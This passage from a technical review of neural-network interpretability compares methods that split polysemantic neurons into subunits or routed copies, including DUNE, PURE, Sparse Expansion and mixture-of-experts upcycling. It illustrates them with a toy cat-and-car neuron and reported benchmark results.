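Hesse and colleagues replace a polysemantic channel with three new ones. The first concept channel keeps all the original weights except those from inputs that matter clearly more for the second class. The second concept channel does the reverse. Inputs that belong clearly to neither class now count twice, so a residual channel holds only those inputs, and the network subtracts it:

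original = first concept channel + second concept channel − residual channel

The margin sets how clear the difference must be. An automatic search finds the margin that makes each concept channel most active for its own class relative to the other channel.

This works for the shared circle, where assigning each input to only one subunit failed. If all three channels keep the full bias of −1, the biases also add up correctly, and the values are as follows.

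| What is present | Cat channel | Car channel | Residual channel | Cat + car − residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle and whiskers (a cat) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle and window (a car) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Whiskers and window | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Whiskers and a window together still activate the original neuron by interference. Both concept channels stay at 0, and the whole response comes from subtracting the residual channel's value of −1.

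### What happened to channel 1660

Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 is relevant to two ImageNet classes, digital clocks and cauliflowers. The similarity of its relevance lists is 0.47, just below the limit. On images not used to make the split, one new channel responded to clocks about as strongly as the original did but barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the opposite. Hesse and colleagues also generated artificial images to excite each channel. The original channel's image contained clock parts and cauliflower patterns. The new channels' images were cleaner, although a faint cauliflower pattern remained in the clock channel's image, perhaps because the channels still share many inputs.

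They then measured every channel in the layer that they had classified as polysemantic. The table gives each new channel's average value as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| Images | First concept channel | Second concept channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The negative percentages show that the ReLU comes after the new channels are summed, because a channel that ended in a ReLU could not go below zero. This agrees with the claim that the network's output stays the same, since a separate ReLU on each channel would change it.

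On the same measure, the subunits of the toy cat-and-car neuron score 150% and −50%, so the ResNet-50 channels are cleaner. If the three channels reproduce the original, each row should sum to 100%, but the rows sum to 105% and 104%. Hesse and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The residual's 0% is only partly reassuring, because the measurement covers just the images of one class or the other on which the channel mattered. It leaves out images that mix parts of both concepts, where the example relied entirely on the residual. It also leaves out ImageNet's other 998 classes. If a channel responds to a third concept through inputs that matter for neither of the two classes, both new channels respond to it.

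Hesse and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. It needs labels, splits a channel into only two concepts at a time, and depends on thresholds they set by hand.

### Finding the groups without labels

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that includes three of the same researchers, removes the need for labels and for a residual channel. The method starts from the positions in images where a neuron's activation is highest. In a convolutional network, a position is a location in the feature map, and in a vision transformer it is a token, which represents one patch of the image. The main experiment uses 400,000 positions, roughly a sixth of the 2.6 million or so sampled, at two per ImageNet training image.

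For each position, the method multiplies every incoming weight by its input, giving a contribution vector that shows how much each input added to the pre-activation. It then rescales all the vectors to the same length, so only the pattern of contributions matters. For the cat-and-car neuron, every cat gives (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and every car gives (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71).

A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of similar vectors. It determines the number of groups automatically and leaves out isolated or ambiguous vectors. Each group stands for one presumed concept and gets one subunit. The group's representative is the average of its vectors, with more weight on those that clearly belong.

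DUNE uses the representatives to divide each input's weight among the subunits. A subunit's score for an input is the size of that input's entry in the subunit's representative. DUNE splits the weight equally among the smallest set of top-scoring subunits whose lowest score, multiplied by a margin ρ between 0 and 1, exceeds every score outside the set. If no set qualifies, all subunits share the weight.

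For example, if three subunits score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the top subunit doesn't get the whole weight, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 is less than the second score, 0.5. The top two each get half and the third gets none, because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is more than the third score, 0.1. DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most strongly to their own groups relative to the others. Each subunit's share of the bias equals its average share of the weights.

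The neuron with the shared circle now splits into two subunits without a residual. Each gets half of the circle's weight and half of the bias. For a circle with whiskers, the cat subunit outputs ½ + 1 − ½ = 1 and the car subunit outputs ½ − ½ = 0. A circle with a window reverses these outputs. For whiskers with a window, each subunit outputs ½, and the two outputs again add up to the original 1.

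Some concepts can't get a subunit this way. By default, a group must contain at least 1,000 positions, and an ImageNet class provides at most about 2,600, so a concept found in only part of one class may be too rare. The method also misses whatever pushes a neuron strongly below zero, because it collects only the highest activations.

### How clean the subunits are

The main experiment splits the final layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The units being split are the 768 outputs of a linear projection that takes 3,072 neurons as input. The network adds these outputs to the running total that passes from layer to layer, without applying a nonlinearity first. DUNE produced about eight subunits per output, or roughly 6,100 in all.

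Bağcı and colleagues compare these with several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It doesn't split individual neurons, and its reconstruction is approximate, so substituting the reconstruction for the layer's activations changes the network's output.

Three measures assess how clean a unit is. The coherence score is the similarity between DINOv2's own representations of the 100 images that activate the unit most. SIM@1 takes the single concept that best describes the unit, uses another model to estimate how strongly that concept is present in new images, and correlates those estimates with the unit's activations. For the third measure, three vision-language models each compare the nine images that most activate one unit with the nine that most activate another, and choose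 the more coherent set. Reconstruction is a separate measure, the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the units reproduce.

| Units | Coherence | SIM@1 | Comparisons won | Classification accuracy | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.49 | 43% | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.59 | 8.13 | 27% | 84.27% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.56 | 33.01 | 56% | 81.26% | 84.75% |
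| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.92 | 31.80 | 57% | 82.86% | 90.28% |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 67% | 84.29% | 100% |

The subunits are much cleaner than the original neurons on every measure, and accuracy doesn't drop. They clearly beat the SAEs on coherence, but lead by only about one point on SIM@1, not much more than the variation between DUNE's own runs. Among the other methods, only a matrix factorisation won more of the judges' comparisons (78%), and it lowered accuracy by six points.

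Although the subunits are cleaner, they are still some way from representing one concept each. SIM@1 is a correlation in percent, so 34.09 means that the best single description correlates with a subunit's activations at about 0.34 on average, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that all these scores are proxies and may not capture whether a unit represents one concept that people would recognise.

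The comparison with the SAEs is also not quite even, because DUNE's subunits receive the projection's 3,072 inputs, while the SAEs receive only its 768 outputs. Two concepts that are mixed in the outputs may still be separate in the inputs. One baseline, a transcoder, also receives the 3,072 inputs. It scored well below DUNE, but it used the same plain architecture as the weakest SAEs. It did better than the plain SAE on DINOv2 but worse on a second vision transformer, so the value of the extra information is unclear.

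DUNE's gains were larger still on that second model, which was trained on labelled images. Coherence rose from 36.42 to 71.05 and SIM@1 from 11.31 to 42.90. The weakest result came from ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network. Its coherence rose from 9.94 to 32.66 after the split, but SIM@1 barely changed, from 18.2 to 18.53, and the judges preferred the units of three SAEs to DUNE's.

### Dividing the weights at random

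A random division is the most useful control because it adds the same number of subunits and preserves the function equally well. Bağcı and colleagues ran this control on DINOv2.

| Division, about eight subunits per neuron | Coherence | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 36.2 | 10.49 |
| Random groups of weights | 35.71 | 13.42 |
| DUNE with k-means clustering | 52.67 | 35.56 |
| DUNE with HDBSCAN | 64.85 | 34.09 |

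The random split did not change coherence and raised SIM@1 by only three points. We should expect this because, with thousands of inputs, every random group contains some inputs for each of the neuron's concepts, so each subunit is a weaker and noisier version of the whole neuron. The contribution patterns must therefore account for nearly all of DUNE's improvement. In Fixed Parameter Expansion, by contrast, random groups often raised accuracy as much as groups based on estimated features.

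Other controls show how much the result depends on the measure. When Bağcı and colleagues clustered the layer's raw activations and used the centre of each cluster as a feature, coherence reached 80.08, far above DUNE, while SIM@1 fell to 25.68. They had expected the high coherence because the score measures similarity in the same space where the clusters were formed. DUNE's coherence may also benefit because the score uses the model's own representations. However, DUNE still scores higher than the original neurons, 67.98 against 59.91, on a similar measure that uses representations from CLIP, a separate image model.

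One experiment varied the clustering settings one at a time, with about four subunits per neuron. Of nine variants, the default settings gave the highest coherence and the lowest SIM@1. Compressing the contribution vectors before clustering raised SIM@1 from 28.64 to 39.18 but lowered coherence from 62.72 to 54.24. So even with this method, there is no single best division.

The number of subunits isn't a count of a neuron's concepts either. The average rose from four to eight when DUNE started from 400,000 positions instead of 60,000, and to eleven when it also accepted smaller groups. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings to match the size of the SAEs.

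One experiment fixed the margin ρ for all neurons to test whether subunits should share inputs. Coherence stayed between 61.86 and 64.51 for every ρ from 0.05 to 0.95, then dropped to 50.07 at ρ = 1, where each input goes only to the highest-scoring subunit and none are shared. The drop suggests that real concepts often share inputs, as the cat and the car share a circle. However, SIM@1 hardly changed, so only the coherence results support this.

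### Repeating the split, and its cost

Across three repeated runs, DUNE's subunits matched with an average similarity of 91.66%, compared with 86.85% for the Archetypal SAE, the most stable of the SAEs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each SAE run started from different random weights, while DUNE has no random start. Its three runs repeated the same calculation on the same data, so only small numerical differences in the clustering could change the result. These differences were enough to lower the similarity below 92%, which suggests that some of the groups are not sharply defined.

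Splitting the DINOv2 layer took 26 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, using code that Bağcı and colleagues describe as unoptimised. The larger network took 436 milliseconds to process a batch of 256 images, compared with 374 for the original.

### Language models

The same procedure works on language models, although the gains are less consistent. Bağcı and colleagues applied it to one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, with about 25 subunits per neuron. They used four tests. In AutoInterp, a language model writes a description of a unit from examples, and the score measures how well that description predicts whether the unit is active on new text. The simulation test also requires predicting how strongly the unit is active. In the intruder test, a judge looks for the one passage out of five that doesn't activate the unit. The embedding test measures whether an independent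 text model can tell activating passages from others.

| Test | Original neurons | DUNE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | 62.1 | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| Simulation | 1.5 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Intruder | 20.3 | 20.8 | 27.8 |
| Embedding | 66.9 | 69.5 | 83.0 |

DUNE again left the model's predictions unchanged, while the SAE reproduced 94.3% of the variation in the layer. But guessing would score 20 on the intruder test, so by that measure the subunits are barely more coherent than chance and no more coherent than the original neurons.

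The low score depends partly on what counts as active. Subunits are nonzero on almost every input, so weak and unrelated responses count as activations. When Bağcı and colleagues counted only passages that reached at least 75% of a unit's maximum, DUNE's intruder score rose to 38.3, still below the BatchTopK SAE's 42.63. With a 25% threshold, DUNE's AutoInterp score was 85.5, the highest of any method. Its strongest responses therefore seem fairly clean, and its weaker ones much less so. Results for another layer of Gemma and for a second model, Qwen3 0.6B, were also mixed.

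For example, an automatic description of neuron 543 was "mathematical limits and infinity", but the neuron also responded to a passage about a chicken-and-waffles restaurant. DUNE divided the neuron into 24 subunits, and the evaluation described six of them. These six respond to mathematical notation, sports scores, measurements, copyright notices, definitions in program code, and words for wailing. The passages behind each description fit it well, but they are among the passages that activate the subunit, so they can't show what else it responds to.

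### One threshold for the whole mixture

The main objection to this approach is that it divides a neuron's inputs without giving the subunits their own thresholds. If the input contains one cat part and one car part, each subunit contributes ½, the ReLU receives 1, and the neuron fires as it does for a whole cat. Better clustering can't fix this, because a split that preserves the function also preserves its interference. The next layer still receives only the total, even in DINOv2, where no ReLU directly follows the sum.

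On this view, the subunits only separate out partial sums that anyone could calculate from the original weights and inputs without changing the network.

Dividing the activation between subunits is at least accurate, and it can be useful. When a picture contains both a cat and a car, the neuron's activation is 3. Deleting the neuron removes both signals, but setting only the cat subunit to zero leaves an activation of 1½, which still signals the car. If real subunits track concepts this well, a researcher should be able to remove one concept from a network's behaviour without affecting the others.

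Bağcı and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. For a photograph of a cake, for example, they asked the model "Is there a cake in the image?" and calculated how much each subunit contributed to the answer "yes" over "no". They then suppressed the subunits that contributed most, asked for a caption, and checked whether it left out the cake but still mentioned the other objects. The test covered 2,955 image-concept pairs.

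They tried many suppression strengths and suppressed different shares of the total support for "yes". The table compares settings that removed the target concept about equally often.

| Units suppressed | Setting | Target concept removed | Other concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 100% of the support, set to minus half the maximum | 55.4% | 41.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 20% of the support, set to minus half the maximum | 52.9% | 60.4% |
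| DUNE | 80% of the support, set to zero | 54.1% | 67.0% |

At about the same removal rate, editing subunits kept 67% of the other concepts, while editing whole neurons kept 41%. This counts against the objection that subunits are mere bookkeeping, because they identify a concept's contribution to a neuron's value well enough to allow a more selective edit, even though the network never uses them separately. It doesn't refute the objection, because the edit works by changing the neuron's total value, which is all that later layers receive.

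The experiment also lacks the random-split control that was so informative for coherence. Even a random split would give a researcher smaller pieces to choose from, some supporting "yes" and some "no". Suppressing only the pieces that support one answer might be more selective than suppressing whole neurons. Without steering results for random groups, it is hard to say how much of the advantage comes from separating concepts.

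### Parts that can be removed

The edits also affect other concepts. Setting DUNE's subunits to zero for all of the support removed the target from 69.1% of captions, but only 56.3% of the other concepts survived. The cat-and-car neuron shows one way this can happen. The cat subunit carries half of the threshold, so its value is −½ when the picture contains a car and no cat. Setting it to zero raises the neuron's activation from 1 to 1½.

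Parameter decomposition methods are meant to rule this out. They too divide a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, but they add other requirements. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also requires that each part be simple and that the network need as few parts as possible for any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter test of whether a part is unused. Removing the unused parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output, even if an adversary picks the most damaging combination.

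Dividing the cat-and-car neuron into two subunits fails this test because removing the unused cat subunit changes the response to a car. Making the bias a separate part fixes this. The cat part is then x₁ + x₂, the car part is x₃ + x₄, and the third part is always −1. For a car, the cat part is 0, so removing it has no effect. One cat input and one car input together still activate the neuron, but the division now shows that both are necessary for that response.

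To meet the stricter requirements, Bushnaq and colleagues have to train their parts, whereas DUNE computes its division directly from contribution patterns. Their training has been done on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each part also reads a particular combination of a layer's inputs and writes to a combination of its outputs, instead of belonging to a single neuron. The method therefore produces a different set of components rather than an unfolded version of each neuron.

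### What neuron-by-neuron splitting misses

DUNE splits every neuron independently, so it can find the same concept many times. If two neurons each respond to both cats and cars, splitting them gives two cat subunits and two car subunits. The 6,100 subunits in DINOv2 therefore probably represent far fewer than 6,100 concepts. Merging similar subunits would shorten the list, but Bağcı and colleagues point out that the result would no longer be exact.

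The subunits' values are also dense and partly negative. Almost every DUNE subunit has a nonzero value for any token, whereas most of the SAEs in the comparison have a target of about 20 active features per token. A reader therefore can't identify the concepts present just by listing the active subunits. Negative values are also awkward to interpret. The cat subunit's −½ for a car is only that subunit's share of the threshold, and doesn't mean that the picture contains the opposite of a cat.

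So far, Bağcı and colleagues have applied DUNE only to linear layers and to convolutions whose filters cover a single position. The principle of adding before the nonlinearity also holds for larger filters, but attention heads combine information differently and would need another method.

A more basic limit is that DUNE can fail to separate concepts that arrive through the same inputs. Suppose the previous layer has one neuron that fires for both cats and cars and another that fires only for cats. The neuron we want to split has weights (1, 0), so it receives input only from the first. Its contribution vector is (1, 0) for both cats and cars, so the clustering finds one group and DUNE leaves the neuron whole. Bağcı and colleagues describe neurons with one group as effectively monosemantic, but this one responds equally to both concepts.

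The weights (1, 0) can be divided exactly into a cat subunit with weights (0, 1) and a car subunit with weights (1, −1), each of which responds to only one concept. DUNE can't find this division because it only shares out weights that the neuron already has, and the cat subunit needs an input that the neuron doesn't use. Parameter decomposition allows this division in principle, since its parts can use any combination of inputs. How far DUNE can separate a neuron's concepts depends on how far the previous layer has already separated them.

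## Can inputs be routed among identical copies instead?

Inputs can be routed among identical copies of a neuron without changing the output, because every copy computes the same activation. The copies keep all their incoming weights, and a gate uses the input to set each copy's share of the original neuron's contribution. With a good gate, each copy is used for only one concept. But the gate then has to distinguish the concepts, so the value of the split depends on how accurate the gate is and how much computation it adds.

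### Gates that sum to one

Suppose a neuron with activation h(x) has K exact copies, and the gate gives copy k the value gₖ(x). If the gate values add up to 1 for every input, then

Σₖ gₖ(x)h(x) = h(x)

This holds for any nonlinearity because the gate multiplies the nonlinearity's output. Each copy keeps the original's full outgoing weight. Net2WiderNet is the special case in which every gate value is the constant 1/c.

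The earlier result that an exact ReLU replacement must keep the original hyperplane doesn't rule out routing, because it concerns weighted sums of ReLU units. A gate instead multiplies two input-dependent quantities. A gated copy may have extra bends, or even jumps, where the gate switches, but these cancel between the copies.

For the cat-and-car neuron, the cat copy's gate value can be the cat inputs' share of the total input, (x₁ + x₂)/(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), and the car copy's can be the remaining share. If all four inputs are zero, both gate values are ½.

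| What is present | Original | Gate value of cat copy | Cat copy after gating | Car copy after gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| One cat part only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One part of each | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Cat and car | 3 | ½ | 1½ | 1½ |

Whiskers next to a wheel still produce a total of 1, because the gate can only divide the false signal between the copies. This soft gate gives half to each, although there is no cat or car. A hard gate, which sends each input to a single copy, would have to break the tie and send the full signal to either the cat copy or the car copy. We could add a third copy for such cases, which would keep false signals out of the other two without changing the output. But the gate would then have to recognise a complete cat, which is harder than comparing two sums.

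A gate that chose copies at random would also preserve the output, but it would not separate cats from cars. If a hard gate sends 10% of cats and 10% of cars to the wrong copy, the cat copy's average activation is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for cars, so its selectivity score is 0.8. A gate that is right half the time gives a score of 0.

The gate in the example also reads as many inputs as the neuron itself. Anyone with an accurate gate could use it to label the original neuron's activations without making copies. The copies become useful only if we then treat them differently, for example by pruning or training each for its own inputs.

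One advantage of routing over dividing the incoming weights is that a gate can read inputs the neuron ignores. The neuron at the end of the previous section has weights (1, 0). Its first input fires for both cats and cars, and the second, which it ignores, fires only for cats. DUNE can't split this neuron by clustering contributions, but a gate can split it by reading the second input and sending the activation to the cat copy whenever that input is active.

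### Clustering a neuron's strongest images

In practice we don't have a gate, so researchers have tried to derive one from the images that activate a neuron most. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took the 100 strongest images for each neuron they studied in a late layer of Inception V3, an image classifier. They recorded the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 channels for every image, then grouped images with similar values. After removing outliers and groups of fewer than five images, they averaged each group to get a direction in activation space that represents one concept.

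Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and the method found a direction for each. A third group, of three net-like images, was too small to keep. The method split neuron 5 into peacocks and vans. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. A strict threshold for counting two images as similar separated scuba divers from other underwater scenes, and a looser one merged them.

O'Mahony and colleagues checked the concepts with eight people, three of them experts in the field. In each of four questions, every participant correctly picked out the one image that belonged to a different concept. They also agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the strongest images for each direction belong together, though the test was small and covered concepts from only eight neurons.

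Each direction combines all the neurons in the layer, so the directions don't divide the original neuron's activation. But they could serve as a gate if we assigned each new image to the nearest direction. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) made this kind of assignment in *PURE*, using a different description of the images.

### How PURE makes virtual neurons

PURE starts from the hypothesis that a polysemantic neuron is where several circuits meet. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together perform one task. If cats and cars activate a neuron through different circuits, different neurons in the layer below should be responsible for each activation.

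For each of the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, PURE calculates how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, using the same activation-times-gradient measure as Hesse and colleagues. For a single active ReLU neuron, this gives the same contributions as DUNE. K-means clustering then divides the 100 lists of contributions into a number of groups that the researcher chooses, usually two. The centre of each group defines a "virtual" neuron. PURE calculates the contributions for each new image and assigns it to the nearest centre, which amounts to a hard gate.

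In the running example, the cat centre is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the car centre is (0, 0, 1, 1). One cat part and one car part give (1, 0, 1, 0), which is equally far from both centres, so the assignment is arbitrary. A complete cat and a complete car together give (1, 1, 1, 1), which is also equally far from both, and the method assigns the whole activation of 3 to one virtual neuron and none to the other.

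Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the last layer before the classifier in three sizes of ResNet, trained on ImageNet. In ResNet-50 they found one neuron that responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another that responded to both lipstick and boars. To measure how polysemantic a neuron was, they took the images that activated it most, cropped each to the part that activated the neuron, embedded the crops with CLIP, and divided them into two groups. If crops from different groups are much further apart than crops from the same group, the neuron probably has two meanings. By this measure, a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons were noticeably more polysemantic than the rest.

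Dreyer and colleagues conclude that most neurons in the layer are rather monosemantic, whereas O'Mahony and colleagues had reported some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed. The two groups studied different networks, and the scuba diver example shows how much such a count depends on where one draws the line between concepts.

Dreyer and colleagues mainly compared PURE with clustering the layer's activations, as O'Mahony and colleagues had done. PURE's groups were more distinct according to CLIP, in all three networks and for every number of groups from two to five. They came close to groups made from the cropped images with DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as an ideal visual separation. PURE probably does better than activation clustering because a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the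 rest of the layer can respond very differently to two images because one contains an aeroplane and the other a boat. The contributions to that neuron, which PURE clusters instead, leave most of this out.

But PURE, like DUNE, can't split the neuron with weights (1, 0). Clustering the whole layer's activations might split it if other neurons distinguish cats from cars.

PURE also failed on some neurons whose strongest images came largely from a single class, such as lacewings. Those images were so similar that the algorithm put them in one group and everything else in the other. Elsewhere, CLIP seemed to be wrong. One neuron responds to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears, and CLIP treats these as two concepts because the objects look different. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether disentanglement should separate what looks different to a person or what is different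 to the network, and they leave human evaluation to future work.

Even where the groups are clean, PURE assigns every image outside the top 100 to one of the same centres, including images that activate the neuron through a third concept.

### Why virtual neurons are hard to visualise or edit

A virtual neuron is the original neuron plus a rule, outside the network, for sorting its activations. Hesse and colleagues, whose own method builds separate channels, argue that this makes standard tools such as feature visualisation "non-trivial or even impossible" to apply.

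Feature visualisation changes an image in small steps that raise a unit's activation. On the cat side of PURE's boundary, the virtual cat neuron has the same activation as the original neuron, so the search changes the image in the same way, and adding car parts still raises the activation. For example, the input (1, 1, 1, 0.9) is slightly closer to the cat centre than to the car centre, and its activation is 2.9, compared with 1 for a cat alone. The image that most activates the virtual cat neuron would therefore contain a cat and almost an entire car. If the search crosses the boundary, the activation drops to zero.

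The soft gate has a milder version of this problem. Its cat copy reaches 1½ when a whole car appears with the cat, because the gate splits among the copies an activation that already contains the interference.

Editing is awkward too, because a virtual neuron has no weights of its own to change. We could set the original neuron to zero whenever PURE assigns an image to the cat centre, but this requires a partial backward pass for each neuron and each image, which Dreyer and colleagues say takes slightly more computation than clustering activations. Also, if a picture contains both a cat and a car and PURE assigns it to the cat centre, the edit removes the whole activation of 3, whereas setting DUNE's cat subunit to zero would leave 1½ for the car.

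### Sparse Expansion

*Sparse Expansion* builds the gate into the network and makes the copies differ by pruning them, or setting some of their weights to zero. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* to study why some neurons in language models work poorly after pruning.

The method works through the feed-forward layers one at a time. It collects the inputs that a layer receives on sample text, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and uses k-means to divide them into clusters, 16 in most of the experiments. Each cluster gets a copy of the layer's weights, and new inputs go to the copy with the nearest cluster centre. At this stage the copies are identical, so the network computes exactly what it did before. An existing algorithm, SparseGPT, then prunes each copy, choosing which weights to remove so that the output changes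 as little as possible on that copy's cluster. The pruned network is not retrained, and it only approximates the original.

Sawmya and colleagues looked for the neurons that need this most by examining the distribution of values that each neuron computes before any nonlinearity. Most neurons' values form roughly a bell curve, but a few neurons' values form irregular shapes. To measure the irregularity, the researchers rescaled every neuron's values to the same mean and spread, then calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values would have to move to form a bell curve. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron scored 0.050 and an irregular one 0.524.

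Neurons with high scores also tended to drive similar inputs further apart, according to a second measure. Sawmya and colleagues call such neurons entangled, reasoning that a neuron shared by many features must distinguish similar inputs. Pruning the 3% of neurons with the highest scores in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B damaged the model much more than pruning a random 3%.

Entanglement in this sense may not mean mixing concepts. A perfect detector that takes one value for half of all inputs and another value for the rest would score about 0.54, even though it responds to a single concept. If a neuron adds up many small, unrelated signals, its output would tend towards a bell curve and it would score close to zero. Sawmya and colleagues designed the measure to predict trouble with pruning and did not compare it with concepts that people can name.

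After the split, Sawmya and colleagues measured the same distance within each cluster. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, it fell for 98% of the most entangled neurons, by a median of 42%, and for 68% of all neurons. Routing may not account for the whole drop, since they also found that pruning alone makes the distributions of entangled neurons more bell-shaped. The entangled neurons' ability to drive similar inputs apart fell much less, by a median of 9%.

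The benefit for the model was modest. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after pruning half of the weights.

| Model | Unpruned | One pruned copy | 16 pruned copies with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.12 | 5.71 | 5.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.57 | 5.05 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.90 | 3.88 |

Routing undid about a fifth of the damage in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. It helped more when pruning was heavier. With 90% of the weights removed, routing reduced the error in the irregular Llama neuron's output by 77%, compared with 18% for the random one.

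Sixteen copies, each with half its weights set to zero, still hold eight times as many nonzero weights as the original layer. Routing also made a layer 1.1 to 3.1 times slower than a single compressed copy. Sawmya and colleagues don't consider the method practical without further work on its memory use.

*Sparse Expansion* also differs from PURE in using one set of clusters for a whole layer, whereas PURE sorts the inputs separately for each neuron. A boundary between cats and cars would help the cat-and-car neuron, but not another neuron in the layer that mixes clocks with cauliflowers. To help every neuron at once, the clusters would have to be fine enough to separate the concepts that each neuron mixes.

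### Do copied experts specialise?

Developers of language models apply the gating identity to whole layers. In "upcycling", they copy a trained model's feed-forward layer into several experts, add a router that selects a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word), and continue training. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2026) notes that the output at first matches the original model's, whichever experts the router selects, because the experts are identical and the weights given to the selected ones sum to one.

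This last condition is easy to break. *Router Upcycling* (2025) describes a version in which the router's weights sum to one over all the experts, but only the selected experts contribute to the output. If eight experts had equal router weights and two were selected, the layer's output would shrink to a quarter of its original size.

Exact copies in an ordinary layer receive equal updates, but routed copies process different tokens, so training can make them differ, though it often does so poorly. Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) examined models with eight experts after training on 500 billion tokens in *Drop-Upcycling*. When the experts had started as exact copies and the penalty for uneven use applied to the model as a whole, the router always chose the same two experts and used the others little or not at all. Applying the penalty to each layer separately reduced this imbalance but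 did not significantly change performance.

Their remedy replaces half of each copy's weights with random values before training. After training, some experts specialised in Japanese text, English text or program code. The average score over 12 tasks was 40.3, compared with 37.4 for exact copies and 39.1 for copies with added noise. But the new model no longer computes the old function, even at the start of training. *SPRI* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which duplicated experts lack diversity but unstructured changes can disrupt what the original model had learned.

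*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found that the longer the original model had trained, the more slowly its upcycled version improved. The paper's explanation is that the copied weights are already close to their best values. Late splits had a similar disadvantage in Fixed Parameter Expansion.

Choosing the router deliberately works better than leaving one to emerge. Like *Sparse Expansion*, *Enhancing Mixture-of-Experts Specialization via Cluster-Aware Upcycling* clusters the layer's inputs, starts the router from the cluster centres, and gives each expert a simplified version of the weights fitted to its cluster. Cao and colleagues instead trained the router on labelled text, using 256 examples each of biomedical, legal and general text. For each specialised domain, they then updated only the router and the matching expert. The router chose correctly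 for 90–98% of specialised inputs, compared with 43–70% without this supervision.

With Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 68.4 on biomedical tasks and 69.0 on legal ones, while plain duplication scored 51.0 and 55.7. Routing can't explain the whole difference, because the plain version also updated every other weight in the model and lost much of its general ability. The experiment shows that identical copies can take on separate roles if someone specifies the roles in advance. But "biomedical" is a broad role, and an expert for it contains thousands of neurons that may each respond to many medical concepts.

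Evidence on what experts represent is mixed and comes mostly from models in general rather than from copied layers. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well a single neuron could predict each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or features of program code. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models did better than those in ordinary models, especially when the router selected a small fraction of the experts. However, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it, so the router had done some of the sorting. They also took the best expert for each concept, which gives a model with many experts more chances to succeed.

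They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *RouterInterp* (2026), however, reports that the features that best predict when the router will choose an expert are more related than a random collection but still fall into many distinct groups. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), we shouldn't expect a router's categories to match human ones unless training includes an explicit objective for that. Similarly, experts in the toy models of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) organised around coherent features when their starting weights encouraged it.

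The most informative measurement of neuron splitting would follow one neuron into all its copies. In an upcycled model, the neurons at the same position in each expert start as copies of one neuron, so a researcher could record what each responds to after training and see whether they have divided the original's concepts. Sawmya and colleagues came closest by tracking individual neurons across pruned copies, but they recorded the shapes of the neurons' output distributions, not the concepts behind them.

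## Do wider networks have more single-concept neurons?

Wider networks often have more neurons that respond to a single concept, but width alone doesn't reliably produce them. In the published experiments, how rare the features were, how training started, and how many neurons could be active at once often mattered more than width. The wide networks in these experiments were also trained directly, rather than made by widening a trained network with copies of its neurons. The results can therefore show that a wide network with single-concept neurons exists, but not that training can reach one from copies of polysemantic neurons.

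### Toy networks of different widths

Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to compute the absolute value of every input feature. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 3 features and 6 neurons, the trained network used this solution, and each neuron responded to only one feature.

They then gave a network 100 features and only 40 neurons, although a clean solution would need 200 neurons. When every feature was always present, all 40 neurons were monosemantic, which left at least 60 features without a neuron. When each feature was present in 10% of the examples, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. So a layer of the same width can be fully monosemantic or fully polysemantic, depending on how often the features are present. The experiment doesn't show the effect of adding neurons,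 because the width stayed at 40.

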